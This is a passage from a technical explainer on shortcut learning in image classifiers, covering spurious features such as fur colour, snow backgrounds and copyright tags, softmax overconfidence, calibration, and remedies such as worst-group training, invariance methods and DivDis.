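for some positive number $\rho$, that is, if it tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. Training lowers the loss by using whatever is useful in this sense. The formula has no term for whether people can see the feature, or for whether a tiny change to the pixels could reverse it. A faint pattern that goes with dogs in training and in the held-out test lowers the loss on both, just as a muzzle does. By the only measure the network was given, using it is correct.

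People may be able to detect these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments with two types of adversarial picture in which people agreed with the machine's label more often than chance. Researchers also disagree about whether such patterns count as real properties of the world, as the title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) shows. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. Still, the test scores alone show that a network can do well on ordinary pictures for reasons no one would have had in mind.

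### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) argue that many of these cases are one phenomenon, which they call shortcut learning. They arrange the possible rules in nested groups. Only some rules fit the training examples, and only some of those also do well on a held-out test from the same source. Within that last group, the intended rule keeps working on pictures that differ systematically from the training set, while shortcuts fail.

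The stars and moons could be sorted by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules pass the held-out test. The location rule fails when the shapes are moved, and the counting rule fails when they are resized. Geirhos and colleagues say that which rule is the intended one depends on who is judging.

Animals learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by seeing slight differences in wall colour. This was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for the odour, the rats' apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared.

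This account defines a shortcut by when it fails, so what counts as one depends on which new pictures someone tries. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists two other definitions. Under one, a feature is a shortcut if its link with the label isn't causal. Under the other, it is a shortcut if small changes to the input can overturn it. The paper proposes a formal definition that compares two features, illustrated here with fur colour and species.

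Take pairs of pictures that show the same species but different fur colours. For each pair, score 1 if the classifier gives both pictures the same answer and 0 if not, then subtract 1 if the correct labels are the same and 0 if not. Call the average $S_{\text{fur}}$. Do the same for pairs with the same fur colour but different species, and call that average $S_{\text{species}}$. Fur colour is a shortcut relative to species if $S_{\text{fur}}$ is the lower of the two, and the size of the bias is

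$$\frac{S_{\text{species}} - S_{\text{fur}}}{2}$$

A classifier that sorts only by fur colour always gives different answers for a light dog and a dark dog, so $S_{\text{fur}}$ is −1. It gives the same answer for a light dog and a light cat, so $S_{\text{species}}$ is 1, and the bias is 1. For a classifier that sorts by species, both averages and the bias are zero. Lee and colleagues' network, which scored 95.0% on the colouring it was trained on and 40.3% on the reverse, has a bias of about 0.59, assuming it did equally well on dogs and cats.

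The definition is useful because it makes a vague charge measurable. But it takes the correct labels as given, so it can't be used to determine which rule was intended. It also needs pairs in which fur colour and species would give different labels, and a training set of light dogs and dark cats has none. Li and colleagues also prove that any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut feature by their definition, so the interesting question is which feature it is.

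Studies have not produced a clear ranking of which architectures are most prone to shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted marks in training pictures whose position and brightness went with the label. Vision transformers made almost no use of the pictures' real content, especially when they had no information about where each patch came from. Convolutional networks trained with small steps relied on the marks less. Yet a vision transformer comes closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' table. The two results don't really conflict, because the tests measure different things and the networks were trained differently. But they do suggest that a network's architecture is a poor guide to which rule it will learn.

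### Bad preferences or a bad task?

One could take this as evidence that networks are biased toward the wrong rules. A child shown a few dogs identifies others by shape and would hardly consider file size or faint pixel patterns. On this view, the solution is to build systems that learn more like children.

Another interpretation is that the networks' biases are reasonable and the task was poorly chosen. A network that used only tiny patches of each image did well on ImageNet, so the task did not require recognising whole shapes. When Geirhos and colleagues changed the training pictures, the same architecture relied on shape. Networks for medical images came to rely on colour, which doctors often use too. The patterns invisible to people did predict the labels, and the loss rewarded only that.

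For ordinary photographs, the second reading explains more. It doesn't explain Shah and colleagues' last experiment, in which networks relied on a feature that was right 95% of the time and did not use others that were always right. The networks performed badly on the measure they were given, and better labels would not have helped. The cause was the order in which gradient descent learns features.

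However, a preference for simple rules also eliminates nearly all the silly rules that fit a set of photographs, so it isn't wrong in general.

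## Why the failure does not show

Ordinary software often fails visibly. A program written to open photographs will usually stop with an error message if someone gives it a text file. A classifier only does arithmetic on pixel values, so any grid of 187,500 values yields a score, and therefore an answer, whether the photograph shows a dog, a goat or a carpet. When a network that relies on fur colour labels a dark dog as a cat, it goes through the same steps as when it labels a light dog correctly.

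Ordinary software can also fail unnoticed. A payroll program with an outdated tax rate may print wrong payslips for months. But an accountant can work out the correct pay, and a programmer can find the line that contains the rate. A network's weights contain no readable line about fur, and nobody has a definition of "dog" in pixel values to compare them with. Developers have to judge the learned rule indirectly, mostly from the network's test score, its confidence and some of its answers.

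### Twice the errors at new camera sites

A held-out test set comes from the same source as the training pictures, so a shortcut that works on one usually works on the other. Measuring this effect requires a second test set from a different source. Beery, Van Horn and Perona built one from camera-trap pictures in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). Biologists fix these cameras in one place in the wild, where heat or movement triggers them, so the background hardly changes from one picture to the next and no photographer chooses the shot.

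Their collection had 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 categories of animal, including bobcats, coyotes and cats. They trained a network on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from the same cameras on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine other sites. They used the last site to choose which version of the network to test at the new sites, an advantage that many developers wouldn't have. The table shows the share of wrong answers, leaving out pictures with no animal.

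| What the network classified | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| The animal, cropped from the picture | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| The same crops, counting a burst of pictures as right if any one was | 5.5% | 12.1% |

The errors more than doubled in every row. The mix of species was similar at the two groups of sites, so it probably doesn't explain the increase. Cropping helped at both, but it didn't close the gap, perhaps because a rectangle around a bobcat still includes some ground and the same lighting. The experiment measures how much accuracy the network lost at new sites, but it doesn't show which features caused the loss.

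A developer with pictures from only the ten familiar sites would have expected an error rate of about 8% on the crops but got nearly 20% at new sites. More pictures from the familiar sites would not have helped much. In a separate experiment, accuracy on crops from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10,000 training examples to reach the error rate at new sites that it reached at familiar sites with 500.

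Moving to a different region can be worse. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy sometimes fell "catastrophically" because of both new backgrounds and new species. The problem is still current. *WildIng* (2026) uses the 2018 pictures, along with others from the Serengeti, to test a new method for recognising animals across regions.

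A held-out test can even favour the worse of two classifiers. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. One could use everything in the posts, including author names and header lines. For the other, the researchers removed many of the features they expected to be useless elsewhere. On held-out posts, the first was 94.0% accurate and the second 88.6%. On a new collection of websites about the two subjects, the first was 57.3% accurate, not much better than chance, and the second 69.0%.

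### A goat that is 99.3% dog

A classifier can assign high confidence to pictures it gets wrong, so a developer can't rely on low confidence to pick out the errors and send them to a person. Beery and colleagues' network misclassified a bobcat at a new site as a cat in three pictures in a row, with an average confidence of 82%. It misclassified another bobcat as a raccoon with 84% confidence.

Part of the reason lies in how a network calculates its confidence. The formula given earlier needs only one score, but most networks compute one for each category and convert them all into probabilities with a function called softmax:

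$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for category $k$, and the sum runs over all the categories. Suppose someone gives a network that knows only dogs and cats a picture of a goat, and it computes a score of 6 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". Then

$$p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{e^6}{e^6 + e^1} = \frac{403.4}{403.4 + 2.7} \approx 0.993$$

The two probabilities must add up to one, so a low probability for "cat" means a high one for "dog", even when the picture shows a goat. Softmax uses only the difference between the scores, so −20 for "dog" and −25 for "cat" would also give 99.3%. Even if such low scores meant that the network had found hardly any sign of either animal, softmax would discard that information. The 99.3% may be a fair comparison between the two labels, since a goat has a muzzle and legs like a dog's. It is a mistake only if someone reads it as a 99.3% chance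 that the picture shows a dog.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for a very common type of network, the scores move further apart as pictures become less like anything in training. The toy classifier with one weight for fur and one for head shape behaves the same way. With weights of 4 and 0.8, it gave a light dog a score of 4.16 and a confidence of 98.5%. Doubling both inputs doubles the score to 8.32 and raises the confidence to 99.98%. Tripling them raises the confidence to 99.9996%, although no training picture had fur that light.

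A ReLU network replaces negative sums with zero, as in the layered networks described earlier. For any given input, some of its units pass their sums on and the others output zero. As long as the same units stay switched on, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum per category, like the toy classifier. There are only finitely many patterns of units on and off. If someone takes a picture and multiplies all its values by a larger and larger number $\alpha$, the pattern eventually stops changing. From that point each score changes at a constant rate, and the score with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead. For almost any starting input $x$, therefore,

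$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \, p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof requires that no two categories have identical weights in any of these patterns, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and $\alpha$ can't grow without limit. So the team tested networks trained on real pictures, including one that had learned the ten categories of CIFAR-10. They gave it random noise and multiplied the values until its confidence reached 99.9%, typically by a factor of about 8. That pushed most values beyond what a picture can contain, so they moved these back to the nearest allowed value. The network still had more than 95% confidence in some category for 99.9% of the resulting noise pictures.

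Some networks avoid this behaviour. Hein and colleagues also proved that another type of network, which scores an input by its distance from stored training examples, gives all categories nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from every stored example.

### Good calibration on familiar pictures

Developers often check whether a classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 80% confident in its answers for a thousand pictures, about 800 of them should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. It recommended a simple remedy called temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number, chosen using held-out pictures, before applying softmax.

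Dividing the scores by 2 reduces the goat's to 3 and 0.5, and the network's confidence in "dog" falls from 99.3% to 92.4%. But the same division also lowers its confidence for every real dog. Temperature scaling changes none of the classifier's answers, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. With two categories, it doesn't change the order of confidence either, so if the network was more confident about the goat than about some spaniel, it still is.

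A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and use the wrong rule. In a dataset with equal numbers of dogs and cats, 90% of the dogs might have light fur and 90% of the cats dark fur. A classifier that looks only at fur colour, and gives "dog" a probability of 90% for every light animal and 10% for every dark one, is right 90% of the time. Its confidence is always 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated on a held-out test with the same proportions. At a shelter where the fur colours are reversed, it would be right 10% of the time with the same confidence.

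Newer networks have improved in this respect. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compares older models with current ones on distorted ImageNet pictures and on real changes in the kind of picture. As the changes grew more severe, the older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the newer ones shifted only slightly toward overconfidence. A 2018 finding that confidence is useless on unfamiliar pictures may therefore not hold for a recent model. However, calibration can be measured only on pictures that belong to one of the model's categories, so these results don't cover a goat shown to a model that sorts dogs from cats.

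### Wolves in the snow

People can look at the pictures and answers themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well this works in an often misreported experiment on telling wolves from huskies. They deliberately built a bad classifier by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

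They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations showing which parts of each picture had most influenced the answer.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
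|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before seeing the explanations, more than a third of these fairly well-trained students trusted a classifier that relied on snow, although both mistakes they saw pointed to it. The explanations seem to have helped a lot. But the group was small, and every student answered the same questions twice about the same ten pictures, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations.

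### The horse and the copyright tag

The researchers in that study knew about the snow in advance. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues reported a shortcut that nobody had planted. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network already trained on ImageNet, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small local patterns in each part of a picture.

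The older method did much worse than the network on most animals. On the usual measure, it scored 42.3 out of 100 for dogs, compared with 76.2 for the network, and 59.9 for cats, compared with 81.1. For horses the two were nearly level, at 80.5 and 81.6. In hindsight the horse score was a reason to be suspicious, but a developer would more likely have seen it as a good result.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the score. For many horse pictures, the older classifier's heatmap was brightest on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. When the team edited the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer labelled it "horse". When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled that picture "horse". Removing the tag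 made practically no difference to the neural network's output. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the collection's organisers and the people who entered competitions based on it had overlooked the tags for years.

The older classifier used other shortcuts besides the tag. It recognised boats largely by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". Many of the horse pictures without a tag came from jumping competitions, and in those it relied on the hurdles.

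The neural network also had a shortcut, but it was harder to find. The network only took square pictures, so the researchers had padded oblong ones by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced smooth blue strips, and the network had learned to identify aeroplanes by them. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing. The shortcut was found only when a program grouped similar heatmaps together and the aeroplane heatmaps formed unusually distinct groups. Explanations can therefore reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, but a person looking at them one by one may miss it.

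The horse tag is a better example of this kind of failure than the tank story often told in popular accounts, because the horse pictures exist and anyone can check them. In the tank story, the US Army trained a network to find tanks hidden among trees, and the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ on the decade, the country, the kind of tank and whether the giveaway was weather, shadows or the way someone developed the film. None leads back to a first-hand report. *Detecting Tanks* points out that even the earliest written versions describe the story as a legend or possibly apocryphal. The story most likely began at a conference in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, by his own later account, suggested from the audience that a network might only have learned to tell a bright picture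 from a dim one. Nobody is known to have confirmed his suggestion.

### When people see the repetition and don't mind

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the husky study's suggestion that people will distrust a classifier once they see what it uses. Müller and Klausing showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" from a simulated AI system. As an explanation, each person saw five other pictures that the system supposedly treated as similar. The system was using the background if all five had the same one as the original, and ignoring it if the backgrounds varied.

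An instruction video had warned that too much similarity raises doubts about whether a system will recognise other pictures, but people's average rating of the system's work did not differ significantly between constant backgrounds (55.0 out of 100) and varied ones (53.6). Their ratings did depend on a relevant feature, the person's distance from the tracks, averaging 60.1 when it stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. When distance varied, they preferred a constant background. Only five of the 59 people clearly preferred varied backgrounds overall.

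Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have ignored the background and answered the easier question of whether the pictures matched in ways that matter for danger. The participants were novices and the system was not real, so railway or machine learning experts might do better. The explanation was also harder to interpret than the one in the husky study, where a highlighted patch of snow showed the problem directly. Here, people had to notice that something repeated across five pictures and then realise that the repetition was bad.

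### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

Since neither test scores nor casual inspection reliably reveals a shortcut, researchers have developed more specific checks. One is to detect pictures unlike those in training and refuse to classify them. The simplest version rejects any picture on which the network's confidence falls below a threshold. Hein and colleagues tried this on their CIFAR-10 network. They chose a threshold that let 95% of familiar test pictures through, then counted how many unfamiliar ones also passed. They also trained a second network to have low confidence on noise, including noise they had adjusted to make that network as confident as possible.

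| Unfamiliar pictures | Average confidence, ordinary network | Passed | Average confidence, trained on noise | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5% | 81.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Photographs from 100 other categories | 76.4% | 71.5% | 76.4% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 67.7% |

With ten categories, a network that gave each one equal probability would have a confidence of 10%. The ordinary network averaged 94.9% on familiar pictures, so its confidence did drop on the others, but not enough to be much use as a filter. The extra training worked almost perfectly on noise and fairly well on house numbers, without reducing accuracy on familiar pictures. It made no real difference for ordinary photographs of other things, and a photograph of a goat is much more like those than like noise.

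These figures are from 2018, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) covers many other methods. A better detector might well catch most goats. Dark dogs are a different problem, because the toy classifier trained on light dogs and dark cats had 98% confidence that a dark dog was a cat, which would pass nearly any threshold. A detector that doesn't use the classifier's confidence would have trouble too, because dark fur and dogs' heads are both familiar and only the combination is new. Nearly every new photograph contains some new combination, such as a known breed on an unknown sofa. To reject the dark dog but accept the dog on the sofa, the detector would need to treat the combination of fur colour and species as important, and nothing in the training pictures indicates that it is.

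### Changing the picture

Editing the horse pictures is a more direct check. Such checks are older than computers. In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1911 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when the person asking didn't know the answer, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts. The horse had been responding to slight changes in the questioner's posture. Researchers now call a classifier that relies on such cues a Clever Hans predictor.

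Clever Hans's questioners had always known the right answer, so Pfungst tested the horse with questioners who did not. A developer can test a horse classifier in the same way by adding the tag found in horse photos to a photo of a car. If the classifier's answer changes, it is using the tag, whatever its test score. For pets, a developer could darken a light dog's fur in a photo, or cut the dog out and paste it onto a cat's cushion.

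This check gives the clearest evidence of the three, but only about features that someone thought to change. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to find where to look. Without them, few people would have thought to paste a copyright notice onto a sports car, just as few would think to test whether a pet classifier depends on file size. Passing one such test is also a poor guide to performance on others, as D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests showed. An edit can also change more than intended. Darkening a photograph of a white poodle may blur the curls, so a wrong answer could be due to either change.

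### Measurements inside the network

A more recent approach is to look for warning signs in the network's internal values, using only familiar pictures. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements from the layer just before the output. Each picture produces a list of numbers in that layer, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so the dog pictures form one cloud of points and the cat pictures another. The researchers measured the shape of these clouds, including their effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud spreads out, counting only the spread that matters for telling the categories apart.

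Researchers trained networks of five designs, with many different settings, on one set of categories, such as those in CIFAR-10. Then they tested how well the networks' features worked for sorting pictures from other categories. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the familiar categories differed greatly on the new ones. Those with a lower effective dimension, or a lower value of a related measure called utility, tended to do worse. Both measures predicted the results much better than ordinary test accuracy did.

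The finding about dimension is a little surprising, because clouds with fewer dimensions are easier to separate under Chou and colleagues' own formula if nothing else changes. Features that have become very specialised for the familiar categories may have lost information needed to recognise other categories.

The team also examined 20 published network designs, each with an older version and a newer one that was more accurate on ImageNet. Where the older version had higher dimension and utility, it also did better on other collections. In those cases, a developer who chose the version with higher ImageNet accuracy would have picked the worse one for use on other collections.

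This could be a useful warning when choosing between networks, and it requires no pictures from the new setting. But it predicts how well a network's features will work for new categories after someone trains a new final layer on them. Chou and colleagues relate their result to shortcut learning, but a classifier that keeps its old categories and is given a picture of a dark dog is a different case. Their measurements also describe a whole network, so a shelter could not use even an accurate warning to identify which animals are in the wrong building.

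## How the choice of rule can be narrowed

A developer who finds that a pet classifier relies on fur colour can add pictures of dark dogs and light cats to the training set, and a few hundred may be enough. But sometimes no such pictures are available, or nobody knows which kind is missing. Other remedies add information that the labelled pictures lack. They differ mainly in how much of that information a person has to supply, and in whether they help against a shortcut nobody has thought of.

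### Naming the feature to ignore

Kim and colleagues sorted the Kaggle pictures by fur colour to test a way of making a network ignore a specified feature. They started from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. After ordinary training on 10,047 pictures of light dogs and dark cats, it classified 75.0% of dark dogs and light cats correctly. When they swapped the two sets, training on the 6,738 pictures of dark dogs and light cats, it classified 66.5% correctly.

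The method adds a small second network. The early layers of the ResNet turn a picture into a set of internal values, and the last layers turn those values into "dog" or "cat". The small network receives the same values and learns to predict the picture's colours from them. The early layers learn to make those colour predictions worse while still helping the last layers get the labels right. To do this, the computer reverses the sign of the slopes that come back from the small network, so that a step that would have improved the colour predictions makes them worse.

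At first the classifier learns to use colour, because that is quick, and the small network learns to read colour from the internal values. Then the early layers begin to lose it. By the end, the small network predicts colours badly, and Kim and colleagues attribute this to missing information, not poor training. The quantity they want to make small is

$$L + \lambda\, I(b;f)$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $b$ stands for the picture's colours, $f$ for the internal values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent.

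| Method | Trained on light dogs and dark cats, tested on the reverse | Trained on dark dogs and light cats, tested on the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.0% | 66.5% |
| Pictures converted to greyscale | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 90.3% | 87.3% |

Converting everything to greyscale is the obvious cheap remedy, but a light dog is still light in greyscale. (The method also did better on Kaggle's own test pictures. Their labels weren't public, so Kim and colleagues used another network's answers as the correct ones.)

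These results seem to conflict with those of Reimers and colleagues, whose penalty made almost no difference when every dog was light and every cat dark. This is probably because Kim and colleagues' network had already learned from ImageNet, and their colour labels were more detailed than "light" or "dark". The labels were automatically generated, shrunken copies of the pictures, with each colour value rounded to one of eight levels. Internal values that encode only the species can share at most one yes-or-no fact with such a copy, or $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ units of mutual information. Values that track colour in detail share much more, so the penalty on them is higher. A crude "light or dark" value would still be penalised about as much as species, so the earlier training presumably helped determine which of those two the network used.

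The method works only on a feature that someone has named, and even then the gain can be small. Kim and colleagues trained a network to tell women from men using only photographs of younger women and older men, and used the method to train it to ignore age. Its accuracy on older women and younger men rose only from 59.9% to 68.0%. They suggest that age and gender are harder to separate in faces than colour and species are in pets, and warn that people need to understand a bias well before they try to remove it.

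*Discover and Cure* (2023) tries to automate the naming. It searches a prepared bank of concepts for any whose link with the label changes between parts of the data, then alters the training pictures to weaken that link. This would help a developer who hadn't thought of fur colour, as long as the bank includes it. The paper acknowledges that a bank built with a generative model may have its own biases. A pattern that people can't see or have no word for is unlikely to be in any bank.

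### Labelling subgroups

Instead of telling a network which feature to ignore, a developer can require it to do well on every combination of feature and label. With pets, the groups would be light dogs, dark dogs, light cats and dark cats. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

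$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $g$ for a group, $N_g$ for the number of training pictures in it, and $\ell_i$ for the loss on picture $i$. During training, the computer keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and takes larger steps for pictures from those groups. Someone has to record the group of every training picture, but the finished classifier doesn't need this information.

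To test the method on pictures, they built a collection called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest, so that in the training set 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A network could get all 56 wrong and lose 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. The table shows the results on new pictures for a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet.

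| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, with large weights penalised | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group, with large weights penalised | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| The same, with extra allowance for small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The networks in the first two rows labelled every training picture correctly, so their loss was close to zero in every group and worst-group training had almost nothing left to improve. Penalising large weights stopped the networks from memorising the exceptions. Ordinary training then largely failed on them, while worst-group training had to find a rule that worked for them too. The allowance in the last row adds $C/\sqrt{N_g}$ to each group's loss, for some constant $C$, because performance tends to drop more from training pictures to new ones when a group is small.

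The group labels may matter more than the special loss. In a further comparison with more tuning, accuracy on the worst group was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% when the network was simply shown all groups equally often, and 91.4% with worst-group training.

Imperfect group labels can still help. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs, where hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut. They gave the method labels for lipstick instead of gender, along with four distracting attributes such as eyeglasses. It scored 78.9% on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% using the gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. But lipstick is a close stand-in for gender, and someone had to choose it. Missing labels can also be a problem. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), worst-group training on Waterbirds reached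 83% on the rare groups with complete group labels, but with some labels missing it did no better than the 60% from ordinary training.

Examples within a group can also differ from one another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up a rare group in Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell noticeably for most methods. Sagawa and colleagues' method scored higher after the change. The paper attributes the rise to labeling errors in the collection, where three species of landbird are labeled "waterbird".

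Some methods try to avoid the need for group labels by guessing which pictures are exceptions. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a network, collects the training pictures it does badly on, and trains another network with extra copies of them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites results on Waterbirds in which the method's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when the settings were chosen for worst-group accuracy, and 62.5% when they were chosen for average accuracy. Much of the information about groups therefore still came from people, through the choice of settings.

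This approach therefore doesn't help much with an unnoticed shortcut. It also doesn't help if the training data contains no exceptions to the shortcut. If all the dogs are light and all the cats are dark, two of the four groups are empty, and sorting by fur colour gives zero loss on the other two.

### Comparing several sources

Invariance methods use pictures from several sources, or "environments", and look for features whose link with the label is the same in every environment. The best known is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from 2019. Ye and colleagues describe several successors.

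Suppose two shelters each have equal numbers of dogs and cats. At one, 90% of dogs are light and 90% of cats are dark. At the other, both figures are 60%. Take a classifier that uses only fur colour, with a score of $w$ for light fur and $-w$ for dark. Its loss at each shelter is lowest when the probability it gives a light animal of being a dog matches the true share:

$$w_A = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.20 \qquad\qquad w_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

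No single weight for fur colour is best at both shelters, but one weight for head shape can be, because head shape is related to species in the same way at both. IRM looks for features like head shape, for which the same final classifier is best everywhere. Its successor, REx, instead compares a classifier's losses across the shelters. A fur-colour classifier trained on both shelters together would give light animals a 75% probability of being dogs, for a loss of 0.40 at the first shelter and 0.73 at the second. This gap suggests that the classifier's rule depends on something that differs between the shelters.

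An invariance method can remove a shortcut that nobody has noticed. If some fine detail in the background went with dogs at one shelter and with cats at another, the method should learn to disregard it. But someone has to record where the pictures came from, and the shortcut's link to the label has to differ between sources. If people at every shelter photograph dogs on grass, then grass predicts "dog" as consistently as a muzzle does. If every shelter has only light dogs and dark cats, so does fur colour. One successor, EIIL, divides the pictures into environments without being told their sources, but it can't produce kinds of picture that the data lack.

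The evidence for these methods is mixed. In the study of missing group labels, they performed better than ordinary training on the rare groups in Waterbirds. But *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) says that no approach so far has made significant progress on shortcuts, apart from collecting more varied training data. The paper presents a rival method, so that judgement deserves some caution.

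### Asking about the right pictures

Lee, Yao and Finn's DivDis takes a different approach. It finds several rules that fit the labelled pictures, and a person then chooses between them by answering a few questions. The method also needs a collection of unlabelled pictures from the place where people will use the classifier.

Suppose the labelled pictures show only light dogs and dark cats, while the unlabelled pile has equal numbers of all four kinds. DivDis trains one network with two final layers, or "heads", which each give their own answer. Both heads must get the labelled pictures right. A penalty also keeps the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled pile low, so that one head's answer reveals as little as possible about the other's. (Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't be enough, since a head could reverse the other's answers on the unlabelled pile and still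 rely on the same feature.)

The four rules that fit light dogs and dark cats make six possible pairs. On the unlabelled pile, species and fur colour give the same answer for half the pictures and opposite answers for the other half, so their mutual information is zero. The two rules that mix species with fur colour have mutual information of about 0.08, and each of the remaining four pairs has about 0.22. Of the four rules, the penalty therefore selects species and fur colour, the two that people would consider sensible.

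A real network can learn many other rules, but Lee, Yao and Finn saw a similar result in a simple experiment with points on a plane. The labelled points lay in two opposite quarters of the plane, and the unlabelled points lay in all four. The heads began with similar rules, which then diverged until one head relied on horizontal position and the other on vertical position.

Next, the computer finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, which here would be dark dogs and light cats, and a person labels a few of them. If the person labels a dark dog "dog", the computer selects the species head. Choosing pictures this way saves a lot of work. If only 2% of the pile were dark dogs or light cats, someone labelling pictures at random would have to label about 50 on average to find one.

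Lee, Yao and Finn tested this on Waterbirds after removing every exception from the training set, so that the background predicted the label perfectly.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.5% | 7.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 44.6% | 26.5% |
| Worst-group training | 55.6% | 47.1% |
| DivDis, with 16 extra labels | 87.6% | 82.4% |

The comparison is lopsided, because the other methods had no unlabelled pictures or extra labels, and Lee, Yao and Finn expected them to fail. In a fairer test, two other methods also received labelled pictures from the new setting, and DivDis did better with four such labels than they did with 128. Having two rules to choose from is not enough by itself. When the team trained two networks separately and used labels to pick the better one, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%, presumably because both had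 learned to use the background.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) presents a similar method. It also reports that several earlier methods for adapting to new settings can't improve on ordinary training when a shortcut fits every training example.

People can also choose between heads without labelling anything new. On Shah and colleagues' pictures of digits stacked on vehicles, heatmaps showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Someone who knows the task is to sort vehicles can choose the right head after seeing a single training picture.

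With DivDis, nobody has to name the shortcut. A volunteer who labels a dark dog may not know that fur colour was the problem. But the unlabelled pile must include pictures on which the shortcut fails. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) calls the share of pictures on which a shortcut agrees with the correct label its spurious ratio. For fur colour, this is 1 in the labelled pictures and 0.5 in the even pile. If it were 1 in the pile too, a head that used fur colour would always give the same answer as one that used species, and the volunteer would have no chance to correct the error.

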